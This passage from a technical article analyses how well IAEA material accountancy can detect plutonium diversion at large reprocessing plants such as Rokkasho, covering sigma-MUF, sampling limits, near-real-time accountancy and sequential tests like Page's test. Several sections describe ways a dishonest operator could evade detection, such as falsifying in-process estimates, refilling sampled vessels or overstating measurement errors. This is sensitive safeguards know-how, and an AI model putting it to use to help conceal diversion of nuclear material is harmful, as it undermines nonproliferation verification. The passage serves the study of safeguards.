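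These calculations also assume that inspectors know sigma-MUF, but they have to estimate it from past measurements. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues, with five inspection periods of ten measurements each, the estimate of the operator's systematic error was uncertain by about 50%. Suppose inspectors at Rokkasho set the threshold at 123 kg, but the true sigma-MUF is 50% larger than they think. False alarms would then occur 14% of the time instead of 5%. That error would change the alarm rate far more than the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium would.

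### How much better could the measurements be?

Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a missing 8 kg in a yearly balance at Rokkasho only if measurement uncertainty fell from 1% to about 0.03% of throughput.

But 1% was a pessimistic figure even in 1990. In March of that year James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated its research on safeguards for reprocessing, gave a talk that appeared in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). Lovett considered a plant with an annual throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium, about the size of Rokkasho. Two specialists, Marsh and Foulkes, thought that an uncertainty of 0.2% was attainable, having earlier been even more optimistic. Others suggested 0.4%. Lovett took the midpoint, 0.3%, as "probably as good a guess as is currently available", which reduced the detectable loss to 75 kg. (By coincidence, this is also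 sigma-MUF in Miller's calculation.)

The following table shows the effect of these uncertainties at the throughput implied by Miller's figure.

| Uncertainty, as a share of throughput | Sigma-MUF (kg) | Loss detected with 95% probability (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Miller) | 75 | 246 | 6% |
| 0.4% | 30 | 98 | 8% |
| 0.3% (Lovett) | 22 | 74 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 15 | 49 | 13% |
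| 0.1% | 7.5 | 25 | 28% |
| 0.0325% | 2.4 | 8 | 95% |

Lovett's lower estimate of measurement error considerably reduces the amount of plutonium a state could divert unnoticed. With a 1% error, a state could take enough for 15 bombs and still have an even chance of avoiding an alarm. With a 0.3% error, that amount falls to 37 kg, enough for four to five bombs. For a diversion of one SQ, however, the chance of an alarm rises only from 6% to 10%, and Lovett agreed that a single yearly balance probably could not account for the plutonium to within 8 kg. Lovett expected more frequent balances to solve this problem.

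### The accountancy verification goal

The IAEA knew that accountancy could not meet the 8 kg target at a large plant, so it used a separate figure, the accountancy verification goal. In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA defined this goal as the smallest diversion that accountancy alone should detect with the required probability and a low risk of false alarm. The goal was one SQ at an item facility, but at a bulk-handling facility it depended on the type of plant, the amount of material and the measurement uncertainty.

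Behind the goal was a quantity called the expected accountancy capability. Lyman gives the formula, which is the 3.29 rule again:

$$E = 3.29\,\delta A$$

Here $\delta$ is the relative uncertainty of the plant's measurements and $A$ is the throughput between physical inventories. Doubling a plant's throughput without improving its measurements would double its $E$. If the agency set the goal at this higher $E$, the plant would still meet it, although the amount needed for a bomb had not changed.

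The IAEA defended this approach. In 1985 it said that most bulk-handling facilities could have a goal of one SQ or less, so the difficulty was limited to a minority of plants. It also pointed out that inspectors still had some chance of detecting a smaller loss. But in a yearly balance at Rokkasho, with the standard 1% uncertainty, that chance would be 6%, compared with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing.

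A better defence is that the goal covered only accountancy. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, so a state that removed 246 kg from Rokkasho would still risk discovery. But the detection probability of cameras and remote radiation monitors is hard to quantify, so Bonner and colleagues leave these measures out of their calculations.

Lovett criticised the goal as out of date as well as lenient. For a plant processing four tonnes of fuel a day, it was 250 kg of plutonium, almost the same as Miller's figure for Rokkasho, and according to Lovett it reflected late-1960s estimates of measurement capabilities. In the mid-1980s the agency decided against updating it because a stricter goal would penalise operators for adopting good measurement procedures. This reasoning has some logic, since a goal that follows each plant's performance gives operators little reason to improve. But it meant that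 at a plant with an uncertainty of 0.3%, a MUF of 100 kg would be more than four standard deviations from zero and still well within the 250 kg goal.

Lovett also noted that inspectors' procedures mostly aimed to detect falsified data at the level of 8 kg. Lovett saw little reason to spend time looking for such small falsifications if an honest balance is uncertain by far more than that.

The agency seems to have dropped the goal soon afterwards. Lyman inferred this from finding no mention of it in the revised Safeguards Criteria of 1991 or the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary. The change did not reduce sigma-MUF, but some people described it as a tightening of standards, because it removed an official tolerance for losses of many SQs. Lyman suggested that dropping the goal could also be a way of concealing "embarrassingly poor capabilities".

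### Expected uncertainties today

The figure Miller used still appears in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, in a table of the relative uncertainty expected when each type of plant closes a material balance. The agency established these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. The right-hand column of the table below applies the 3.29 rule to them, using an SQ of 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium.

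| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Most material a balance can cover if inspectors are to detect one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,850 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
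| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

At full design capacity, Rokkasho would process 240 kg of plutonium in about 12 days. The last two rows matter because some plutonium ends up in forms that are hard to measure. Miller gave the example of cladding hulls, the pieces of metal tubing left when spent fuel dissolves. Instruments cannot accurately measure the plutonium in the hulls from outside, so the error in the plant's cumulative MUF can grow as this waste builds up.

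These percentages are planning standards and do not describe any particular plant. The agency regularly updates its target values for individual measurements, and a modern plant that meets them may do considerably better than 1%.

Cavaluzzi and Gibbs (2013), in *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison*, took three model plants that the IAEA had described in the 1980s, checked their measurement errors against newer target values, and calculated how the standard error of the material balance grew with throughput. They assumed that stocks stayed about the same as throughput increased.

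At a model reprocessing plant with an inventory every six months, inspectors could no longer detect the loss of one SQ with 95% probability once the plant processed more than about 98 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Of the five commercial plants listed, only Japan's Tokai plant, at 90 tonnes, was below that limit, and the others had capacities of 400 to 1,700 tonnes. For a plant making mixed oxide fuel with 4% plutonium, the limit was about 34 tonnes of fuel a year, while the largest plants could make 100 tonnes or more.

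At the 98-tonne limit, the error is about 0.5% of the plutonium processed in six months, half the IAEA's standard figure. Scaling the model up to 800 tonnes a year gives a standard error of at most about 20 kg for each half-yearly balance. The chance of detecting an 8 kg loss in that half-year would then be around 11%. Lovett's estimate gives a similar result, although the method is quite different.

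Losses of low enriched uranium are much easier to detect. At the model fuel plant, inspectors could detect the loss of one SQ up to a throughput of 1,138 tonnes of uranium a year, well above the average plant's 728 tonnes. One SQ is about 2.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%, so the amount to detect is a far larger share of what the plant handles.

National regulators have often set limits as percentages too. Chinese rules cap the standard error at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 1% for different types of plant, the same series as in the IAEA's table. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil plants, sets the limit for plutonium at 0.1% of the active inventory. At a large plant, the active inventory is about twice the throughput. The model reprocessing plant fails to meet this limit at every throughput that Cavaluzzi and Gibbs examined. Yet even a plant that met it could still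 be unable to detect the loss of one SQ with 95% probability if it processed more than 242 tonnes a year.

Cavaluzzi and Gibbs therefore recommend fixed limits in kilograms. For its own facilities, the US Department of Energy already caps the standard error at 1 kg of plutonium once a plant's active inventory exceeds 100 kg, and it requires an inventory every two months. Any plant that complied would have a more than 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg within a single balance period. But the model reprocessing plant exceeds the cap once it processes 53 tonnes a year, one-fifteenth of Rokkasho's capacity, and Cavaluzzi and Gibbs leave open whether larger plants could meet it in practice.

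## Why can a plant that never stops not be sampled like a warehouse?

If a plant closed its material balance more often, less plutonium would pass through between inventories, and each balance would contain less measurement error. But closing a balance requires measuring the stock on hand. This is harder in a large reprocessing plant than in a warehouse, where staff can lock the doors and count, because the plant keeps pumping solution from vessel to vessel while inspectors try to measure it.

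### What a random sample takes for granted

The sample-size formula starts from a list of $N$ items, each with the same chance of selection. This suits a warehouse, where the list stays the same during the inspection and a can that is short of plutonium in the morning is still short in the afternoon. When tanks are connected by pipes, the list can change during the inspection, and a tank that is short in the morning may not be short in the afternoon.

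A hypothetical plant has three tanks that hold 80 kg of plutonium between them. Between noon and three o'clock, the operator pumps 24 kg from tank A to tank B as part of normal production. Inspectors can't sample all the tanks at once, so the total they measure depends on the order of their visits.

| | Tank A (kg) | Tank B (kg) | Tank C (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contents at noon | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
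| True contents at 3 pm | 16 | 34 | 30 | 80 |
| Result if inspectors sample A at noon, B and C at 3 pm | 40 | 34 | 30 | 104 |
| Result if inspectors sample B at noon, A and C at 3 pm | 16 | 10 | 30 | 56 |

Every measurement here is perfect, yet the total is wrong by three SQs, in one direction or the other.

A dishonest operator could create such errors on purpose. Suppose a plant has 12 identical tanks and the operator has secretly emptied one. Inspectors who pick six at random and sample them all at the same moment have a 50% chance of finding it. If they sample the six one after another, and the operator knows the order, the operator can refill the empty tank from another one before they reach it, so they will find six full tanks. Seals and serial numbers make this kind of shuffling difficult in a store, but plutonium solution has no serial numbers.

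### From the cutting machine to the can

Some parts of a reprocessing plant are much easier to measure than others. After the fuel has dissolved, the solution goes to the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of the plutonium. Air bubbles into the liquid through narrow dip tubes, and the pressure needed to push it out shows how deep and how dense the liquid is. An earlier calibration of the tank converts depth into volume. Staff then stir the tank, draw a sample and have a laboratory measure the concentration. This works because the liquid is standing still and is the same throughout.

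Next, the solution enters the extraction columns. In a pulsed column, acid and an organic solvent flow in opposite directions while pressure pulses break the liquid into droplets, and the plutonium moves from one liquid to the other. Its concentration varies along the column and changes with the flow rates, so a sample from one point is a poor guide to the total amount. The plutonium in the evaporator, which boils off water to concentrate the purified solution, is also hard to measure because solution enters and leaves continuously. The plutonium becomes easy to measure again in the product tanks, and easy to count once it is in cans of powder.

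An operator could make the whole plant resemble a warehouse by stopping the feed, rinsing out the columns and evaporators, and collecting the plutonium in tanks. This is feasible for a yearly inventory, but the plant produces nothing during the clean-out, the rinse liquid needs treatment, and some plutonium stays in the equipment anyway. The timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month, and if each clean-out took a week, 12 of them would take 84 days a year. So in most months inspectors have to take inventory while the plant is running.

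### How the problem grew with the plants

The first reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected, West Valley in New York State, did not pose this problem because it processed fuel in short campaigns. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, traces the history from 1969, when inspectors arrived there. After each campaign, the operator had to give the customer a report on the material recovered and lost so that they could settle the bill. The IAEA followed two campaigns from beginning to end. Its inspectors stayed nearby, came in for the important measurements, and mostly watched the operator's staff and wrote down the readings.

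The Barnwell plant in South Carolina, built by the late 1970s, would have ended this arrangement. It was to process five tonnes of fuel a day, continuously, for 200 to 250 days a year, leaving no short campaigns that inspectors could check in time to meet their goals. But in 1977 a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States, and Barnwell closed in 1983, so the IAEA never had to deal with the problem there.

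Inspectors learned to deal with continuous operation at smaller plants. One of these, at Karlsruhe in Germany, processed about 30 tonnes of fuel a year from 1971 to 1990, and inspectors were on duty or on call day and night. They copied readings by hand from the paper chart recorders of 25 tanks. According to Ehinger and Johnson, they could see at a glance from the charts what the plant was doing, which was harder at later plants with digital databases. But even a well-timed sample could mislead them. They discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the measurements missed undissolved fuel particles, which might contain plutonium.

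Japan's Tokai plant, which started up in 1978, processed around 100 tonnes a year. One inspector worked on each of three shifts, and others came every month to verify the inventory while the plant was running.

### The cutoff time and the unmeasurable inventory

The monthly check at Tokai relied on a cutoff time, the moment to which every figure in the operator's inventory refers. The operator has to declare how much plutonium each vessel held at that moment, and inspectors have a limited period afterwards to verify it. In principle, this gives inspectors the fixed list that a running plant otherwise lacks. They can also correct for some movement after the cutoff. If the cutoff in the three-tank example was noon, and reliable level records show that 24 kg entered tank B afterwards, inspectors who sample B at three o'clock can subtract that amount.

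The cutoff time doesn't help with plutonium that nobody can measure directly at any moment. This unmeasurable inventory includes the contents of pipes, pumps, separators and evaporators. Much of it is holdup, but some is solution passing through. The operator estimates it from flow rates and equipment design, or infers it from measurements in connected vessels. A column contains a different amount at full flow than at half flow, so the operator needs estimates for different operating conditions.

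Ehinger and Johnson describe collecting all these data at the cutoff time as a critical challenge at Tokai. The solution was to set rules for choosing a moment when as much plutonium as possible was in calibrated tanks and as little as possible was in places that nobody could measure. Suppose columns and pipes hold 50 kg, estimated with an error of 10%. That alone adds 5 kg to the uncertainty of the closing stock, about twice the sigma-MUF of 2.4 kg at which inspectors can reliably detect the loss of one SQ. If the operator waits until only 20 kg is there, the error falls to 2 kg. Some of this error also cancels between the opening and closing stocks, like other systematic errors, but only if the plant is in a similar state both times.

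### Too few samples at Rokkasho

Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times Tokai's throughput. At that rate it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). This is somewhat less than Miller's calculation implied, but it still averages 18 kg a day, or one SQ every 11 hours. When the IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, Karlsruhe and Tokai were the only plants it could use as starting points.

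Rokkasho has hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA concluded that slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards. By the sample-size formula, inspectors would need to sample 90 of 100 vessels for a 90% chance of detection if a diverter could take a whole SQ from one vessel, and 54 if the diverter needed three vessels. They would have to take all the samples at the same moment.

The plant's automated, pneumatic sampling system follows a preset programme and can draw from only a limited number of vessels at once. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that at the monthly cutoff time it is "impossible to take a statistically adequate number of random samples". Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory where inspectors can get results promptly, so the laboratory is not the obstacle.

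It is also hard to surprise the operator, because inspectors share the equipment with the plant and have to schedule their samples well in advance. Ehinger and Johnson call this a "definite handicap" for random sampling at short notice. A random choice is of little use if the operator learns of it early enough to prepare the chosen vessels. The IAEA added a system that tracks the sample vials and confirms that each sample comes from the correct vessel. This guards against swapped samples, but not against an operator who has topped up the vessel beforehand.

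Early planning should have prevented some of these problems. The IAEA received preliminary design information long before the plant was complete, but it could not yet specify what its safeguards required. The operator's contracts then made the design very difficult to change.

### Checking every ten days

Inspectors responded by verifying the inventory about every ten days, with fewer samples each time. Suppose one of 100 vessels is short of plutonium for a whole month and the equipment can draw 20 samples at once. A single round has a 20% chance of including that vessel. Three rounds, each with a new random choice, raise the chance to $1-0.8^3 = 49\%$. Sixty simultaneous samples would have a 60% chance, so the three smaller rounds close most of the gap. They close much less of it if the shortage arises late in the month, or if the operator moves solution to keep the chosen vessels full.

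As at Tokai, the operator schedules the cutoff for a time when most of the plutonium is in vessels that inspectors can verify. This makes the check more accurate but also predictable. Predictability matters less for a material balance than for a spot check, because plutonium that has left the plant is still missing at the next cutoff. To hide the loss, the operator has to falsify a figure, and the safest choice is the estimate of what is in the columns and evaporators, where inspectors cannot take a useful sample. An operator who overstated that estimate by 8 kg could hide the diversion of a whole SQ.

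### Scale models of columns and evaporators

Frequent checks therefore need a good way to calculate the inventory that can't be measured. Near-real-time accountancy, which applies statistical tests to a series of such balances, requires the operator to declare the stock almost immediately whenever inspectors ask. At Rokkasho, the operator built a scale model of the extraction system and used it to develop and test algorithms that estimate how much plutonium the pulsed columns contain. It also built a scale model of the plutonium evaporator.

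Such a model lets engineers compare the algorithm's answer with a known amount, which they can't do in a working column behind thick shielding. But the comparison covers only the conditions they try, and real equipment may behave differently. For example, the Japanese built an exact copy of the input accountability tank at a demonstration facility before installing the real one. Although a tank is the easiest kind of vessel to measure, they didn't discover until commissioning that air was collecting under the protective sheaths around the dip tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

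The party under inspection also supplies the algorithms. Inspectors can check the calculation and compare its results with measurements in neighbouring tanks, but these checks provide weaker evidence than an independent sample of the contents.

### Rokkasho in December 2026

All experience with these methods at Rokkasho comes from testing, because the plant has never operated commercially. According to Suzuki's *Rokkasho redux* (2023), construction began in 1993 with completion planned for 1997, and tests from 2006 to 2008 revealed technical problems. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has postponed completion 27 times. As of May 2026, the deadline was the end of March 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again,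 while the government's chief spokesman said the deadline had not changed.

In June the company finished explaining its design and construction plans to Japan's nuclear regulator, more than six months late. The company expected to need another three to four months to prepare an amended application, and it was unclear when the review would end, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). As of December 2026, the plant is still not operating.

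The company's provisional plan schedules the first 70 tonnes of fuel for the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins in October of that year, and this fuel would yield 0.6 tonnes of plutonium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). By fiscal 2030, Rokkasho would process 400 tonnes a year, half its design capacity, and separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. With the IAEA's standard uncertainty of 1% and only one material balance a year, sigma-MUF would rise from about 6 kg to 32 kg, and the chance of detecting a missing 8 kg would fall from 38% to 8%.

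## How does near-real-time accountancy work?

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) replaces one large material balance a year with a series of small ones, and analysts test each new MUF together with the earlier ones. Errors in measuring receipts and shipments are much smaller over a week than over a year, but errors in measuring the stock stay the same size, because the tanks are about as full at the end of a week as at the end of a year.

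Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, developed much of the method in the 1970s. In *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979) thought it unlikely that better instruments alone would make conventional accounting good enough for plants much larger than those then operating. They cited an estimate that an NRTA system would cost 5–10% as much as the plant. By then engineers had tested many of the components in working plants, but nobody had installed a complete system in a reprocessing plant.

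### From tank readings to a balance

An international workshop that first met in December 1980 worked out the details of near-real-time accountancy for a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel and 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, gives the plant's stock in process as about 555 kg. About 525 kg of this is in roughly 25 buffer tanks, which hold solution between processing stages. The workshop therefore chose to measure only the tanks. It treated the other 30 kg, in columns, evaporators and similar equipment, as either constant or varying by up to 10%.

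In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. Planners divide the process into units, with the boundaries at buffer tanks, where solution stands still long enough to measure.
2. The operator measures and records every transfer into and out of each unit.
3. At each cutoff time, the operator measures the stock in the tanks and estimates what is in the columns and evaporators.
4. Analysts calculate MUF for the period, for single units or for the whole process.
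5. From the known measurement errors, they work out how much each MUF should vary and how strongly the MUFs of different periods should depend on each other.
6. They test the series and either raise an alarm or wait for the next balance.

Solution stays in one of the model plant's tanks for roughly 8 to 24 hours. The workshop wanted each measurement finished within that time, so inspectors could in principle verify it before the solution moved on.

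Real systems estimate some quantities that aren't measured often enough. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of THORP, a large reprocessing plant in England. Instruments there read the tank levels every few seconds, but plutonium concentration was measured too infrequently for even a weekly full balance. The operator instead inferred the concentration from the density of the solution and closed an approximate balance about once a day. A diverter could defeat this by replacing some of the solution with a plutonium-free liquid of the same density.

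Overstating the stock to hide a loss is harder to keep up. One week's false closing figure is also the next week's opening stock, so the operator has to repeat the overstatement at every later cutoff, or the missing plutonium will appear in a later MUF. A clean-out leaves little material in hard-to-measure places, which makes the falsification much more difficult. This is one reason to keep the periodic shutdown and clean-out, which Hakkila and colleagues wanted NRTA to supplement, not replace.

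### An 8 kg loss in one week

Consider an illustrative plant that processes 160 kg of plutonium a week, or 8,000 kg in a working year of 50 weeks, and has 200 kg in process at any time. The operator measures receipts and stock to 1%. That is an error of 1.6 kg on the week's receipts and 2 kg each on the opening and closing stocks. The purified product is easier to measure. The workshop assumed an error of 0.3% for it, which is small enough to ignore here. If the errors are independent,

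$$\sigma_{MUF} = \sqrt{1.6^2+2^2+2^2} = 3.25\text{ kg}$$

With a weekly false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 3.25 = 5.3 kg. If the state takes 8 kg within a single week (an abrupt loss), the chance of an alarm is 79%, compared with 6% in Miller's yearly balance for Rokkasho, also with a 1% error. The alarm also comes soon after the end of the week, well within the IAEA's one-month goal. The result depends somewhat on measuring the product accurately. If shipments also had a 1% error, sigma-MUF would be 3.6 kg and the chance of an alarm would be 71%.

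These numbers are close to those from more detailed models. Suzuki and Demuth (2011), in *Proliferation Risk Assessment for Large Reprocessing Facilities with Simulation and Modeling*, considered a hypothetical plant with Rokkasho's capacity of 800 tonnes a year. For a 30-day balance period, 3.3 times sigma-MUF was about 11.5 kg, so sigma-MUF was about 3.5 kg. They put the chance of detecting a missing 8 kg at about 74%. Their measurement errors were smaller than the illustrative plant's, so a balance covering a whole month could be of similar quality.

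Dividing the plant into units makes the test more sensitive if the loss comes from one place. Suppose a buffer tank splits the illustrative plant into two halves that hold 100 kg each. Every week, 160 kg flows between them, which the operator measures to 1%. Sigma-MUF is then 2.7 kg for the upstream half and 2.1 kg for the downstream half. To keep the total false-alarm rate at about 5%, analysts set the rate for each half at 2.5%. The chance of detecting an 8 kg loss is 85% if it comes from the upstream half and 96% if it comes from the downstream half.

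A state that took 4 kg from each half would face a detection probability of only about 70%, lower than with a single balance for the whole plant. Extra balances improve the chance of catching losses from particular places but reduce it for losses spread over all of them. Burr and colleagues make the same point about treating every tank as a separate accounting area.

### Testing fifty times a year

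If a plant runs a test every week with a 5% false-alarm probability, it will have an average of 2.5 false alarms over 50 weeks even when nothing is missing, and each would require an investigation. Burr and colleagues describe the current convention as a false-alarm probability of 5% for the whole year, which works out to about 0.1% for each of 50 tests.

| False-alarm probability per week | Alarm threshold (kg) | Expected false alarms in 50 weeks | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one week |
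|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 2.5 | 79% |
| 1% | 7.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.05 | 26% |

In the last row, the threshold is higher than the 8 kg inspectors are looking for, so a diversion of that size sets off the alarm only if measurement errors add another 2 kg. The chance of detection reaches 95% only if the state takes 15.4 kg, almost two SQs, in one week.

Closing the balance every day doesn't solve the problem, because the stock errors would be as large as before. Although daily receipts would average only 23 kg, sigma-MUF would fall only to 2.8 kg. If analysts tested each day's MUF separately and kept the total false-alarm rate at 5% a week, they would have about a 65% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss within one day, compared with 79% for the weekly test.

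They could also wait and test less often. The Karlsruhe workshop compared testing the running total of MUF after each of 35 periods with testing it once at the end. The single test was more powerful than the last test in the sequence, because the permitted false alarms were not spread over 35 tests, but it could not give an early warning. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* treats this as a basic conflict, in which no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. It therefore compares the common tests by the average number of balances each one takes to detect a loss.

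### Why one week's MUF depends on another's

Consecutive weekly balances are linked because the closing stock of one week is the opening stock of the next, and both balances use the same measurement. Suppose the operator measures the stock at the end of week 1 as 3 kg more than it really is. Week 1's MUF will be 3 kg too low, since the balance subtracts the closing stock, and week 2's MUF will be 3 kg too high, since the balance adds the opening stock. The error cancels when the two MUFs are added.

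Neighbouring MUFs are therefore negatively correlated. In the illustrative plant, the stock measurement they share has a variance of 2² = 4 kg², so their covariance is −4 kg². Each MUF has a variance of 10.56 kg², which makes the correlation −0.38.

Calibration errors have the opposite effect. If the instrument that measures receipts reads 0.5% too high for several months, it adds 0.8 kg to every weekly MUF in that time. Suppose the 1% error on receipts includes a systematic part with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Every pair of weeks then gains a covariance of 0.8² = 0.64 kg². For the first three weeks, the variances and covariances are

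$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10.56 & -3.36 & 0.64\\ -3.36 & 10.56 & -3.36\\ 0.64 & -3.36 & 10.56\end{pmatrix}\text{ kg}^2$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of each week's material unaccounted for (MUF). The entries next to the diagonal compare consecutive weeks, which share a stock measurement and a calibration error, and the stock measurement has the larger effect. Weeks further apart share only the calibration error. Systematic error in the stock measurements mostly cancels, as it does in a yearly balance.

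An entry of 0.64 has almost no effect on detecting an abrupt loss, but a 50-week series has 2,450 such entries. If the operator never recalibrated, the sum of the year's MUFs would have a standard deviation of about 41 kg, almost all of it from that 0.5%. This makes a protracted loss, taken little by little, much harder to detect.

### Standardised residuals

Because the MUFs are correlated, analysts can partly predict each one from earlier ones. A high MUF this week may mean that the operator underestimated the closing stock, in which case next week's MUF should be low. A real loss of plutonium would not lower next week's MUF.

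Analysts therefore subtract the predicted value from each MUF. The difference is the residual. They then divide it by its own standard deviation:

$$x_i = \frac{\text{MUF}_i - E(\text{MUF}_i \mid \text{MUF}_1,\dots,\text{MUF}_{i-1})}{\sigma_{r,i}}$$

where $E$ is the expected value given the earlier results, assuming no loss, and $\sigma_{r,i}$ is the standard deviation of the residual. If nothing is missing and the error estimates are right, the $x_i$ are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The field calls them SITMUF, for standardised independent transformed MUF.

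This example leaves out the calibration error to keep the arithmetic short, so only neighbouring weeks are correlated. The predicted MUF for week 2 is −4/10.56, or −0.38, times the MUF for week 1. If the MUF for week 1 is 2.6 kg, analysts expect −1.0 kg in week 2. An actual MUF of −2.6 kg gives a residual of −1.6 kg. Dividing this by the residual's standard deviation, $\sqrt{10.56-4^2/10.56} = 3.0$ kg, gives an $x_2$ of −0.5.

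Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, credits the idea to Pike and Woods, who developed it after statisticians noticed the correlations in the 1980s. The calculation was laborious until Picard found a shortcut. Analysts get all the standardised residuals at once by factoring the covariance matrix into $\Sigma = CC^T$, where $C$ has only zeros above its diagonal, and multiplying the series of MUFs by $C^{-1}$.

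One advantage is that the alarm thresholds now depend only on the length of the series, not on the plant's particular covariances. The prediction also removes some noise. After a few weeks, the standard deviation of a residual in the illustrative plant settles at 2.95 kg, compared with 3.25 kg for the MUF, while an 8 kg loss still shifts the residual by the full 8 kg. The chance of detecting the loss in the week it happens rises from 79% to 86% at a weekly false-alarm rate of 5%, and from 26% to 35% at 0.1%.

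### Page's test

A test that looks only at the latest residual throws away the evidence of earlier weeks. Adding up all the residuals uses that evidence, but a run of low values early in the year can then hide a later loss. Page's test, which dates from 1954 and comes from industrial quality control, keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1}+x_i-k), \qquad S_0=0$$

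Each week, analysts add the new standardised residual to the sum, $S_i$, and subtract a constant, $k$. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. They raise an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold, $h$. Subtracting $k$ keeps the sum near zero while the residuals only fluctuate, so only a persistent or large excess can push it above $h$.

In this invented series for the illustrative plant, the state takes nothing for four weeks and then 4 kg a week. With $k$ set to 0.5, the usual choice, and $h$ set to 5, the false-alarm probability is about 5% over 50 weeks.

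| Week | MUF (kg) | Predicted MUF (kg) | Residual (kg) | $x_i$ | $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 4.7 | −1.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.9 | −2.9 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.1 | −2.7 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 (alarm) |

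No weekly MUF reaches 5.3 kg, the lowest threshold in the earlier table, so a test of single weeks would have missed the loss. The MUF in week 7 is only 2.9 kg, but after two high weeks the prediction was −2.9 kg, so Page's test counts the 5.8 kg difference as evidence of a loss. The test raises an alarm in week 8, but by then the state has taken 16 kg, or two SQs.

With the same settings, an 8 kg loss in a single week would typically raise $S$ only to about 3. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test*, a good rule of thumb is to set $k$ to half the loss that the test should detect, measured in standard deviations. An abrupt loss of 8 kg is 2.7 standard deviations of the residual, so $k$ should be about 1.4 and $h$ should be lower. A small $k$ suits protracted losses better. Analysts may run Page's test twice on the same series, once for each kind of loss.

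### Other tests

The most powerful test depends on how much material a state takes each week. Analysts do not know that pattern in advance, so statisticians have proposed many tests. The Karlsruhe workshop compared eight. Burr and colleagues consider Page's test on standardised residuals "arguably the most versatile", but other tests detect some patterns better.

*Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) describes a computer program that applies three tests to the same data. The user enters the series of MUFs, the plant's measurement errors and the permitted false-alarm probability for the whole series. The program then simulates many series without losses and sets the thresholds so that only the permitted share of them ever causes an alarm. In a model plant with 23 balances, a test of cumulative MUF had only about an 11% chance of detecting 30 kg taken in the last period, because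 the sum by then also contained the measurement errors of all the earlier periods.

Beedgen planned to add a newer test, GEMUF, to cover such cases. It uses the observed MUFs as an estimate of the loss pattern, and its statistic is the sum of the squared standardised residuals. Squaring gives a single large residual great weight, and in Beedgen's simulated series the test clearly detected the 30 kg. It also counts apparent gains as evidence, since a square is never negative. Shoman, Honnold and colleagues (2025) report in *MPACT Safeguards Modeling* that they added GEMUF to MAPIT, Sandia's open-source program for analysing material balances.

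### If the error estimates are wrong

All these tests depend on $\Sigma$, which analysts have to estimate from what they know about the instruments. Beedgen simulated a plant where the error on receipts was 1%, random and systematic, but entered it in the program as 0.3%. Both Page's test and the cumulative test went far beyond their thresholds although no material was missing. With the correct error, the alarms disappeared. According to Beedgen, an operator who is sure that nothing is missing can therefore treat an alarm as a sign that the error model is wrong, and the data may even show which part of it.

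Inspectors can't make that assumption, and a dishonest operator would benefit from overstating its measurement errors. Hakkila and colleagues listed this among the ways a state might deceive the IAEA, along with tampering with the material, the instruments or the data. If the operator of the illustrative plant persuaded inspectors that all its errors were 50% larger than they are, the inspectors would raise the alarm threshold from 5.3 kg to 8 kg. The chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would then drop from 79% to 50%, even if the operator falsified no plutonium measurements.

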